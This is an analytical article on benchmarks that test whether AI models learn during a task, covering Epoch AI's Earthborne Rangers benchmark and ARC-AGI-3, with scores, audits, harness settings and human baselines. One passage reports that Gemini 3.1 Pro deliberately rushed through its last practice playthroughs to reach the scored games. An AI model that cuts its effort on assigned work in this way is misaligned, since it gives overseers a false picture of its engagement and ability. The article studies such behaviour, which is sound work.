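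This is strong evidence against a simple version of Epoch AI's claim, that a model fails whenever its training data contains little of the task. However, the conditions favoured transfer. Programming was one of the first areas for which developers bought training environments, and all of these problems can be approached through Python. The models also had complete documentation and could test each program as often as they liked before submitting it. In an unfamiliar board game, a player has to commit to each move and may not find out for an hour whether it was a mistake.

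## Earthborne Rangers: learning an obscure board game by repeated play

A player who builds a poor deck of cards for Earthborne Rangers is largely stuck with it for the next two to four hours, and can apply the lesson only in the next playthrough. Epoch AI built EBR-bench, a test based on the game, to find out whether models learn such lessons.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* gives a reason to care about this beyond games. Developers test a model's abilities before releasing it. If the model can improve through practice after release, without changes to its weights, those tests don't show the upper limit of what it can do, whether the task is useful or dangerous.

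### What the player has to do

EBR-bench covers the first five in-game days of a campaign that normally lasts 20 to 25. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of 24 cards. The 21 objectives are missions to complete, rewards to unlock and events to trigger, and players have to discover for themselves which ones score.

A model starts with a compressed rulebook and an explanation of the scoring. It can also open the full rulebook, a glossary and a guide to the digital version. It can look up any card and view the map, and if it reads images poorly, it can plan routes with a text tool. In the default harness, the model reasons about its situation, takes an action, receives the result and repeats.

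In July's longer runs, Epoch AI counted only the last 6 of 30 playthroughs, which left a model 24 attempts to learn from. The models had this information, so they could risk ruining a practice playthrough to try an odd strategy.

### How fatigue shortens the day

In Earthborne Rangers, fatigue works like damage in other games. It moves cards from the top of the player's deck to a separate stack, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The deck therefore serves as the player's health, clock and supply of resources.

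Creatures and obstacles cause fatigue until the player neutralises them. An expert does this each round with few resources and has plenty left for objectives. According to Epoch AI, models often rushed towards objectives instead, taking fatigue they could have avoided and leaving resources unused.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day | Rounds in five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 cards | 15 | 75 |
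| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 cards | 7.7 | about 39 |
| Random moves | 3.5 cards | 5.3 | about 27 |

Epoch's daily figures fit a simple formula:

rounds per day = 24 ÷ (1 + fatigue per round)

This formula is an inference from the published numbers. It would make sense if the player starts the day with 24 cards, uses one each round in ordinary play, and loses the rest to fatigue. The formula gives 15 for the expert (24 ÷ 1.6) and 7.7 for the two models (24 ÷ 3.1).

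The lost rounds could explain much of the difference in scores. An expert who completes 20 objectives in 75 rounds completes one about every four rounds, and at that rate a model with 39 rounds would complete about 10. This estimate is rough, since some objectives may open up others, but it suggests that a model couldn't come close to an expert's score without taking less fatigue.

The formula also implies that early improvements bring small rewards. Cutting fatigue from 2.1 to 1.8 cards gives a player less than one extra round a day, whereas cutting it from 0.9 to 0.6 gives more than two. A model could therefore get slightly better at tactics with little change in its score. But Epoch AI also tracked fatigue directly and found no improvement in basic tactics, so this doesn't seem to be what happened in July.

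### Flat scores in July

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below the expert's 20 objectives. Their starting level was reasonable. Epoch AI guessed that new players would complete 0 to 8 objectives in a first playthrough, mostly towards the lower end, and expected the models to beat many of these players. People need a couple of hours of hard thinking to absorb the rules, so they start badly and have much room to improve.

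One problem was that models made poor use of their practice. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave up the last sixth of its practice by ending playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as it could, in order to reach the scored games that followed.

Models also tried few decks. Epoch AI estimated that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest, which makes the choice of deck the most important decision in a playthrough. Players choose one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which gives 32 broad types of deck. A model could have tried most of these once in its 24 practice playthroughs, but every model used a single type in at least half of them, and at least one model used the same type in all of them. Newer models did not try more decks than older ones. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many as Opus 4.8.

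Sticking with one deck sometimes makes sense, because a player who changes decks every time can't easily tell whether a better score came from the cards or from better tactics. But a model that never tries another deck can't find out whether its first choice was weak. A sensible plan would be to try several types of deck early on and then practise with the most promising one.

To test whether the models could play well but couldn't work out the lessons for themselves, Epoch AI gave them all the strategic and tactical advice one experienced player could think of. This added between 2 and 3.5 objectives compared with the ordinary ten-playthrough version. Epoch considered the gain modest, since the advice was close to an answer key.

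Epoch later saw a larger effect from a fuller guide, which included a recommended deck and explicit steps to follow, so the results with the first guide understated what advice can do. It is still unclear whether the models were good at applying advice. General advice, such as a reminder to deal with threats first, leaves the player to decide when a threat is worth the cards. A list of steps removes many of those decisions, so a model can score higher with it without playing any better on its own.

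Epoch AI also let models run code, and tried two programming harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. Neither change helped significantly, although these were ad hoc experiments. Tools had helped far more with esoteric programming languages, where GPT-5.4 could do most of its thinking in Python. In Earthborne Rangers, the difficulty is judging what to do, and running code doesn't remove it.

The evidence for flat scores was weaker than a chart of 30 playthroughs might suggest, because Epoch AI had tested each model in only one to three separate runs. It warned at the time that the scores were so noisy that GPT-5.2, the older model, might be about as good as GPT-5.5. A gain of one objective from practice could easily have gone unnoticed, but a gain large enough to bring a model near the expert would have been obvious.

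### Whether the test held the models back

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, an independent benchmark auditor, to examine the original version of EBR-bench. The auditors found no particular flaws in the tasks and called the game test "extremely well constructed". They had more doubts about it as a test of learning. Learning in the benchmark depends entirely on notes and compaction summaries, and the auditors thought the setup got too little out of both.

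The models often took poor notes. They left contradictions uncorrected and filled the pages with irrelevant anecdotes instead of the long-term strategies they needed. For example, a model might write after its second playthrough that a creature is harmless, and after its fifth that the same creature is dangerous. If it never reconciles the two notes, it may start its sixth playthrough more confused than its first.

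The auditors suggested several changes, most of which Epoch declined:

| Suggestion | Epoch's response |
|---|---|
| Switch off notes or compaction to isolate their effects | Kept both, but added a comparison with runs that allow almost no practice |
| Make models reorganise their notes regularly | Declined, because organising notes is part of the ability it wants to measure |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Tried 18 per run, then stopped because the extra ones cost a lot and had little effect |
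| Warn models before compaction and align it with breaks in the game | Declined, because coping with compaction is part of the ability too |
| Use one compaction method for every model | Declined with some reluctance, because people would normally use each company's own method |

These replies make sense if the question is how well a model learns a new task with ordinary tools. Someone who uses a model at work probably won't choose when it writes summaries or tidy its notes. But the replies are less satisfactory when the results are used as evidence about the limits of AI systems in general. A model might understand the game well, then lose that understanding because a summary left it out. Epoch AI accepts that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure the upper limit of what models can learn.

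Compaction can make a large difference. GPT-5.5 gained 13.3 points from a lower compaction threshold, equivalent to 2.8 of the 21 objectives and about as much as models gained from the first strategy guide. But the threshold doesn't explain July's low scores, because Epoch ran the original tests at 250,000 tokens, which later proved the better setting for GPT-5.5 and, by 3.4 points, for Opus 4.8.

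Two months of revisions followed, making scores from different versions hard to compare. For example, Epoch originally averaged a model's final playthroughs, but from 27 July it took the better of the last two. Suppose a model completes 6 objectives half the time and 10 the other half, for an average of 8. The better of two playthroughs is 10 unless both end at 6, which happens a quarter of the time, so the new method gives an average of 9 even though the model plays no better.

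Epoch also raised the number of runs per model to at least ten, which made the estimates more precise, then cut it to five for its larger experiments in September. In August, it tested models at two compaction thresholds and reported the better result. It stopped in September, but older models kept the higher of their two scores. Picking the better of two noisy scores tends to inflate a model's result, so these older models have a slight advantage over most new ones. If anything, the leaderboard should therefore understate recent progress.

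### The human baseline

The first expert score came from one experienced player's recollections, and nobody had measured how well ordinary people learn this version of the game. Between 15 July and 15 August, Epoch AI ran a baseline study. It recruited 15 people through the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and 2 dropped out early. The remaining 13 had varied experience of Earthborne Rangers and of games in general.

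Participants earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. They received a 25% bonus for reaching 10 objectives, which Epoch labelled "better than AI", and a 50% bonus for reaching 15, which it labelled expert performance. The first label suggests that no model was scoring as high as 10 when the study began.

Human participants played under conditions close to the models'. They used a text interface built on the same game engine, with some colour-coding and boxes to make it easier to use, and had the same information about the game. Epoch strongly discouraged them from looking for help online. They had ten playthroughs, and only the last two counted. Participants could finish early, but had to declare in advance which two playthroughs would count, so that they couldn't simply stop after a lucky game.

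Human participants have one advantage, which is that they remember at least something of yesterday's game without writing it down, whereas a model has only its notes and a summary. Epoch had good reason to leave this in, because people and current AI systems really do differ in this way. But it means a model could fall behind because it remembers badly, even if it reasons about the game just as well.

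The best participant completed all 21 objectives. Epoch AI reports that frontier models have averaged above the median participant since GPT-6 Astra's release and sometimes match the best one. The 13 participants, all from the creators' networks, are too few and too narrowly recruited to represent people in general, and a slightly different group might have had quite a different median. But some already knew the game, so their median should be harder to beat than that of complete beginners.

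This progress doesn't by itself show that the familiarity gap has closed, because EBR-bench doesn't include an equally hard, well-known game for comparison.

Epoch AI plots Earthborne Rangers scores against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. A model above the trend line plays the game better than expected for its general ability. Like effective robustness, this comparison can't reveal a weakness that all models share.

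### One very strong card

Astra's high scores depended heavily on a single card. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, the profile page of one of the researchers who made the benchmark, Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting the card. It lets a player bypass much of the game, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models also played the card, but none worked out how to use it fully.

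On 22 September, Epoch AI banned the card and removed it from all the reference material. It accepted that Astra's approach was legitimate and that the best human participant had used the same card. But it argued that a perfect score had come to depend on spotting one trick, while the benchmark was meant to measure learning across the whole game.

There is a reasonable case against the ban. In July, Epoch described the choice of deck as a player's most important decision and criticised models for exploring too few options. Astra then found the strongest option available. Inventing an excellent strategy for a new game is arguably what the test required, even if the strategy makes the rest of the game easier. The best answer is that once a model completes all 21 objectives, nobody can use the benchmark to tell whether its successor is better or whether more practice would help.

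The timing of Astra's discovery also matters. If Astra recognised the card's power from the card list, before its first playthrough, it was reasoning well about unfamiliar rules, which would be transfer from other training. If it noticed the card's effect during play and wrote this down for later, it learned during the task. It could also have trained on this game or one very like it, which would be coverage. Public advice is too scarce to be a likely source of the trick, but outsiders can't rule out private training data.

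Changing the rules after seeing a result can distort comparisons between models. Epoch AI checked for this by running several other frontier or near-frontier models under the ban, and their scores didn't change significantly. Epoch AI replaced the published scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 with results under the new rule. Astra's published score also comes from runs without the card.

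Human participants played before the card was banned, and the best of them used it, so a model that matches the top human score today does so under harder conditions. Epoch doesn't specify whether its statement about human-level play refers to runs with or without the card. Its claim that models "occasionally" match the top human may refer to runs without the card, since Astra got perfect scores more than half the time with it, but this is a guess based on one word.

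The September update also added a second harness for multiple agents, because models kept trying the same strategies. A single model plays every game with its earlier choices still in its context or notes, which may be why it tends to repeat them. In the new harness, a head agent can direct and message up to four subagents, with up to four games running at once. It could, for instance, give each subagent a different deck, compare the results and choose the best deck for the scored playthroughs, which stay locked until all the practice is over. Epoch runs this as a side experiment, and the leaderboard still shows single-agent results.

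### Learning scores

A high score at the end of ten playthroughs doesn't show that a model learned anything, because it may have played just as well at the start. Comparing its early and late playthroughs can also mislead, because a model told that its early scores don't count may experiment at first and then appear to improve as soon as it starts trying to win.

In July, Epoch AI introduced a better measure, the ablated learning score. ("Ablated" means that something has been taken away, in this case the practice.) One set of runs gives the model the usual eight practice playthroughs and two scored ones. A separate set gives it only two playthroughs and tells it to score as highly as possible from the start. Then:

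learning score = best of the last two playthroughs after practice − best of two playthroughs without practice

For example, a model that completes 12 objectives after practice and 9 without it has a learning score of 3. Each number is the better of two playthroughs, so luck raises both by a similar amount and largely cancels out in the difference. The score may slightly understate learning, because a model in the shorter run can still use lessons from its first playthrough in its second.

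A learning score can also be negative if practice makes a model worse, perhaps because its notes contain bad advice that a fresh model would not have followed. At the time of the audit, Epoch AI found that models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. This result came from a better method and supports Epoch AI's original conclusion.

By October, the results had changed. In one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, while other frontier models improved by 2 to 3 objectives. Epoch AI says more capable models took better notes and learned more from practice.

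A gain of five objectives out of 21 is large, and more than any model gained from the first strategy guide in July. But it is the highest of several noisy results from different settings, so it is likely to be partly luck. Epoch also doesn't say which setting produced it. If that setting allowed the strong card, a single discovery during practice might explain most of the gain. That would still be learning, but narrower than steady improvement at managing fatigue.

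The number of runs also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's score varies by about 3 objectives from one run to the next, and Epoch averages five runs with practice and five without. The difference between the two averages would have a typical error of 3 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 1.9 objectives. A learning score of 2 in one model would be weak evidence of learning, while a score of 5 would be hard to attribute to chance. Small differences between models' learning scores therefore probably don't mean much. Similar gains in several models are more convincing than a gain in one.

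Learning scores also become harder to interpret as models improve. A model that completes 18 objectives without practice can gain at most 3, however well it learns. A weaker model that goes from 8 to 13 would have a higher learning score, though it may not be the better learner. So the score without practice should always appear next to the gain.

Epoch AI calculated learning scores differently for people than for models, because a person can't forget eight playthroughs and start again. It compared each participant's last two playthroughs with their first two. This could exaggerate how much people learned if they weren't trying at first, but a review of the game records found that participants made an earnest effort from the start. Even so, equal learning scores for a model and a person wouldn't mean quite the same thing.

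Epoch's July finding that models don't learn from practice was therefore true of models at the time, but is no longer true of the best ones. This weakens the claim about training distributions. But learning during the task probably doesn't explain all of the improvement since July. If a model gains 2 or 3 objectives from practice and now plays better than the median person, it must also have started from a higher level than July's models did, which points to coverage or transfer. A later section discusses how far the higher starting level reflects a change in companies' priorities.

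### Other tests of learning during a task

Other benchmarks suggest that models could already improve during some tasks before their scores on Earthborne Rangers rose. Continual Learning Bench measures improvement over a sequence of tasks in which the results of earlier work carry forward. The top four entries on Snorkel AI's leaderboard have total rewards between +0.183 and +0.196. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is first and third, GPT-5.4 is second, and Claude Opus 4.7 is fourth. These models are all older than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which showed no learning on EBR-bench. The gap between Sonnet's two entries is almost as large as the gap between first and fourth place, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model learns best.

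EdgeBench allows a more direct comparison because its results include two of the same models. Doubao (2026), the AI brand of the Chinese company ByteDance, describes tasks that reward long effort. Some are optimisation problems, such as planning delivery routes or factory schedules, where a perfect answer is usually impractical to find but a better one is often possible. Others reproduce office work in finance, education, healthcare and law that would take an experienced professional about three full days. Many of these include several rounds of criticism, like those a client might give.

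EdgeBench has 134 tasks in all, and its researchers analysed roughly 38,000 hours of agents working on them. Average scores rose with time along a smooth curve:

S(t) = Smax ÷ (1 + (tmid ÷ t)^β)

S(t) is the average score after t hours. Smax is the ceiling the curve approaches, tmid is the time when the score reaches half that ceiling, and β sets how sharply the score rises around that time. For Claude Opus 4.8, Smax is 0.55, tmid is 0.8 hours and β is 0.93. The formula gives 0.55 ÷ (1 + 0.4^0.93) = 0.55 ÷ 1.43, or about 39%, after 2 hours, and 0.55 ÷ 1.08, or about 51%, after 12 hours. The curve accounts for 99.8% of the variation in Opus 4.8's average score over time, so the measured scores should be close to these values.

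The same calculation for all five models gives:

| Model | After 2 hours | After 12 hours | Ceiling of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 51% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36% | 48% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29% | 39% | 52% |
| GLM 5.1 | 26% | 38% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% | 31% | 34% |

The ceilings are less reliable than the other columns. GLM 5.1 has the highest one, but according to the formula it would need about 700 hours to get within 10% of it, while Opus 4.8 would need less than 9. The measurements cover only 12 hours, so they can't show whether a model would keep following its curve for a month. The curves are also smooth partly because they are averages. If every task improved in a few sudden jumps at different times, the average over 134 tasks would still rise gradually.

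GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each gained about 12 points between the second and twelfth hours on EdgeBench, but showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers. One likely reason is that an agent on EdgeBench can build on its earlier work. If it finds a delivery route of 90 kilometres, it can save the route and look for small improvements. Even a program that changed routes at random and kept the shortest would make progress without learning anything about routes. Each playthrough of Earthborne Rangers starts again from the first day, so a model carries over only what it has understood and recorded.

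Some EdgeBench tasks are also familiar. Route planning and scheduling are standard problems in computer science, and public text describes many methods for solving them. An agent that improves a schedule over 12 hours may mostly be trying methods it already knew. A test closer to EBR-bench would give an agent 12 hours on one unfamiliar problem, then a new problem of the same kind. The agent would keep its notes but none of its saved solutions, and the test would compare it with an agent starting fresh.

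## ARC-AGI-3: games built to be new

The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of how well AI systems adapt to new problems, designed ARC-AGI-3 to remove the help that a player of Earthborne Rangers can get from the rulebook and from better-known card games. It has 135 short, handmade video games, and the player has to work out the controls, the rules and even the goal by playing. The earlier versions, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), used static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, and the best models now score above 90% on both.

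### Keeping familiar knowledge out

The ARC Prize Foundation's in-house studio made the games, as described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

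In the public game ft09, for example, clicking on a tile changes its colour. Small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026, *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*). The player has to discover all of these rules, as well as the controls in later levels that change several tiles at once.

The designers could assume only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, that one thing can be inside another, and that some objects act with intent. They avoided numbers, letters, recognisable pictures of things like keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". The studio publishes each game under a four-character code instead of a name, because a name might give away the goal.

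The studio also tested whether two games were too similar by checking whether one program could solve both in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If each separate solution took 200 lines, a joint solution of 200 lines or fewer would suggest that the games were too alike. This test doesn't depend on how models score, so it avoids the circularity of calling a game unfamiliar because models fail at it. However, it only compares the games with each other. The studio also tried to avoid resemblance to existing video games, but it couldn't compare its games with a company's private training data.

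Twenty-five of the games are public. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test frontier models through their developers' online services, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The withheld games are harder than the public ones and share few of their mechanics.

### Counting actions

The score compares how many actions the model and a person need to finish a level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

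If the person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model scores (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%. If the model needs 20, it scores 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the time a model spends thinking before each move doesn't affect its score.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, at launch, the score for a level could not exceed 1 and the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize relaxed both rules in April 2026. The baseline is now the upper-median player among those who finished the level, for example the third-best of five. A model that beats this player can earn slightly more than full credit on a level, which can offset a slow level elsewhere, but no game can score more than 100%.

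Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth contributes 5/15. A model that matches the human baseline on three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A model that finishes all five levels but always takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%, so a lower score doesn't always mean that a model finished fewer levels. But a model that scores below 1% can't have finished most games, even slowly, because ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, and a model that finished every level at that pace would score 4%.

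To test the games on humans, ARC Prize paid members of the public to attend 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means only that at least two of the ten people finished each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game records that the average tester scored 48%.

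### The first failures

Scores stayed very low for months after the March 2026 launch, then rose quickly. The table uses ARC Prize's results, including those in its *Claude Opus 5* (2026), except for the Opus 4.8 figure, which comes from *OpenAI GPT-5.6* by the newsletter writer Alberto.

| Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
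| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September, Standard harness) | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines why two of the early models did so badly. Staff collected 160 replays and reasoning records, wrote a correct strategy for each game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

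Most often, a model identified what a key did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. Within six moves, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the container and another applied the paint, but it never combined the two actions to reproduce the picture.

Models also mistook the games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as a version of Breakout because of a slight visual resemblance, and it wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.

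Some models completed a level based on a mistaken interpretation of the game's rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions, wrongly interpreting a click as teleporting its character. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never corrected its approach.

The confusion with famous games is the most direct sign that training data was limiting these models, because their knowledge of other games led them astray. Similarly, in the chess variant discussed earlier, strong habits from ordinary chess could make a model play worse. The other errors are harder to blame on unfamiliarity, since a model can misread cause and effect in a familiar task too. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is also in some doubt because the model didn't return its reasoning in the normal test. ARC Prize had to run it in a separate mode that encouraged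 it to describe its thinking, which may have changed how it played.

### What a model remembers between moves

In July, OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found another cause. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans that had led to them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold at most about 42 screens.

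OpenAI changed the settings to keep the reasoning and to compact old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so none of this improvement came from new training data. Some of the earlier failures may also have been failures of memory. ARC Prize had noticed that GPT-5.5 repeatedly tried to identify which famous game it was playing, which may have happened because it no longer had a record of ruling out games such as Tetris.

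ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and a model can preserve its thinking only by writing it in visible notes. The Provider Adapter lets the model use features its developer built for managing context. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the private reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort:

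| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra generally scored higher with more reasoning effort, although it scored lower with low effort than with none. With the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference. This may be because a model using the Standard harness has to reconstruct its understanding of the game from its notes before every move, and longer reasoning helps with that. But the Provider Adapter also raised the score by more than 60 points when reasoning effort was set to none, where there should be little private reasoning to keep. Compaction may therefore account for much of the improvement. ARC Prize did not report separate tests of compaction and keeping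 private reasoning.

Only the Standard harness tests models from different companies under the same conditions. With the Provider Adapter, a difference in scores between two developers' models could come from the models or the context features. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, told The Decoder that this creates "a potential parity issue", but that he accepts it if testers clearly report the settings and costs.

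The same interface can still suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their past reasoning available, so a harness that discards it puts them at a disadvantage. The Standard harness is better for ranking models, but the Provider Adapter is more relevant to claims about what models can't do, because a tester who had seen only Astra's score of 62.7% would have seriously underestimated the model.

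Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

### How Astra played

Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand that it invented for the games. In s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, it wrote a plan for three successive changes as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Other notes recorded the coordinates of the controls, or the player's position and direction. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

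ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added programs to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so this run isn't a fair comparison with people. Strong models took a similar approach to esoteric programming languages, building helper code first.

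With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, a setup that didn't allow code of this kind, Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median includes only people who finished the level, which makes it harder to beat. Frontier models now tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they understand it, to need about as many actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

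The games come without instructions, so a model that finishes one must have worked out its rules while playing, unless it had already seen the game. Astra's result is strong evidence of learning during the task. It doesn't show where the ability to learn such games came from, which could be training on many similar games.

### Whether training on similar games explains the jump

In March, *ARC-AGI-3* argued, much as Epoch AI did in July, that reasoning models could automate a field only if they knew enough about it and could get exact feedback on their answers. It said the models remained "bound to task-specific training". If so, scores on games that exclude specialist knowledge should have stayed low unless developers trained models for those games. Within about six months, the best score on the semi-private games had risen from 0.5% to 62.7%, even without the Provider Adapter.

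Developers could have trained for the test by using its public games as templates for thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize released three games in July 2025 and the full public set in March 2026. It calls such training domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount its effect on the official leaderboard. It believes that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated the numbers in one puzzle into colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test.

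Models can't memorise games that are withheld, but developers can still train them on imitations. ARC Prize accepts a small risk that semi-private games will leak, since it has to send them through the companies' services. The 55 competition games are better protected, but entrants play them without network access, so they can't call a frontier model. The system in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) scored 16.53 in this competition, which gives little indication of how Astra would do on the same games.

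The best independent evidence is Guanghan Ning's test of Claude Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning said this pattern was consistent with training on data from the genre, although his test couldn't show what data Anthropic had used.

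Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad result on an unusual game might be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3.

One would expect targeted training with some transfer to produce a large gain on the famous test and smaller gains elsewhere. However, the difference could also come partly from how ARC-AGI-3 works, because a player must finish the earlier levels to reach the later ones, which carry most of the weight. A fairly small improvement in reasoning could therefore unlock several levels at once and produce a much larger jump in the score.

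ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, and it regards Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation. Its account of Astra doesn't cover the model's training data. Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's gain, according to The Decoder. In its July article, OpenAI explained how settings lowered Sol's score, but didn't say whether Sol had trained on similar games or what caused the gains between models tested with the same official harness, such as the rise from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for Sol.

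The number of moves a model spends exploring could help show whether it recognised a game's mechanics or learned them. For each game, ARC Prize estimates the fewest actions needed by someone who already knows the rules. The gap between this minimum and the best human first attempt shows roughly how much exploration the game requires. Astra probably recognised the mechanics if its first attempt came close to the minimum, and more likely learned them if it experimented early and then played efficiently. Astra used about half as many actions as the median person, which fits either explanation, but ARC Prize could compare its replays with the minimum for each level.

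### Harnesses that worked on some games only

Human designers can also build knowledge of a type of game into the harness. Before the launch, ARC Prize had outside researchers build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, and 0% without it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

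Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games ARC Prize names as the basis for the harnesses. By that account, the harness transferred extremely well to one new game and not at all to another. The Decoder instead presented this as a contrast between a known game and an unfamiliar one, and ARC Prize similarly concluded that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. The result shows that a harness can supply what a model lacks on some games, and that a high score on one game doesn't reliably predict the score on another.

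Lehmann and Vahdati studied whether models could improve their own harnesses. Each model wrote a harness, used it on five development games, received the records and scores, and revised the code twice. The researchers tested the original and both revisions on the same five games and on 20 others not used for the revisions. They ran three independent attempts for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, for a total of 2,025 evaluations (27 attempts × 3 versions × 25 games).

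Before revision, average scores were similar on the development games and the held-out games, at 26.13 and 24.54. After two revisions, they rose by 8.42 points on the development games but only 2.80 on the held-out games. The 95% interval for the held-out change runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average effect could be a small loss or a useful gain. Held-out scores rose in 15 of the 27 attempts and fell in 12.

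The models never kept an earlier version, although the instructions allowed it. Keeping the version that scored best on the development games would have raised the held-out gain to 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68). This suggests that part of the problem was that the models selected poorly among their changes. However, Lehmann and Vahdati devised this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

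The study could reliably detect only average changes of about 6.5 points or more, and repeated tests of a single unchanged harness varied by about 4 points. All 25 games were also public, so some models may have seen them in training. Even so, the larger gain on the development games is a reason to read scores on public games cautiously. Harnesses designed with human guidance have reached 100% on the full public set using Opus 5, but the developers of at least one used that whole set to choose their design, so its score doesn't show how well it would work on new games.

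Stronger models seem to depend less on this kind of help. Astra scored between 92.6% and 97.6% with harnesses it built for itself, and 99.9% on the harder semi-private set with the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategies for the games. A game-specific harness therefore can't explain Astra's best result.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this general intelligence

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said at launch that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove a system had this ability. The games are short and share one format, with fixed rules and clear end points. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Much of ordinary life and work is less structured, and people often have to decide what is worth doing as well as how to do it.

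OpenAI uses a different definition, based on economic work, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that neither score shows whether Astra meets it. ARC Prize's account of Astra's results does not announce a successor to ARC-AGI-3, but says the organisation is exploring how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves and produce open-ended innovations.

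## Whether familiarity with games carries over to other games

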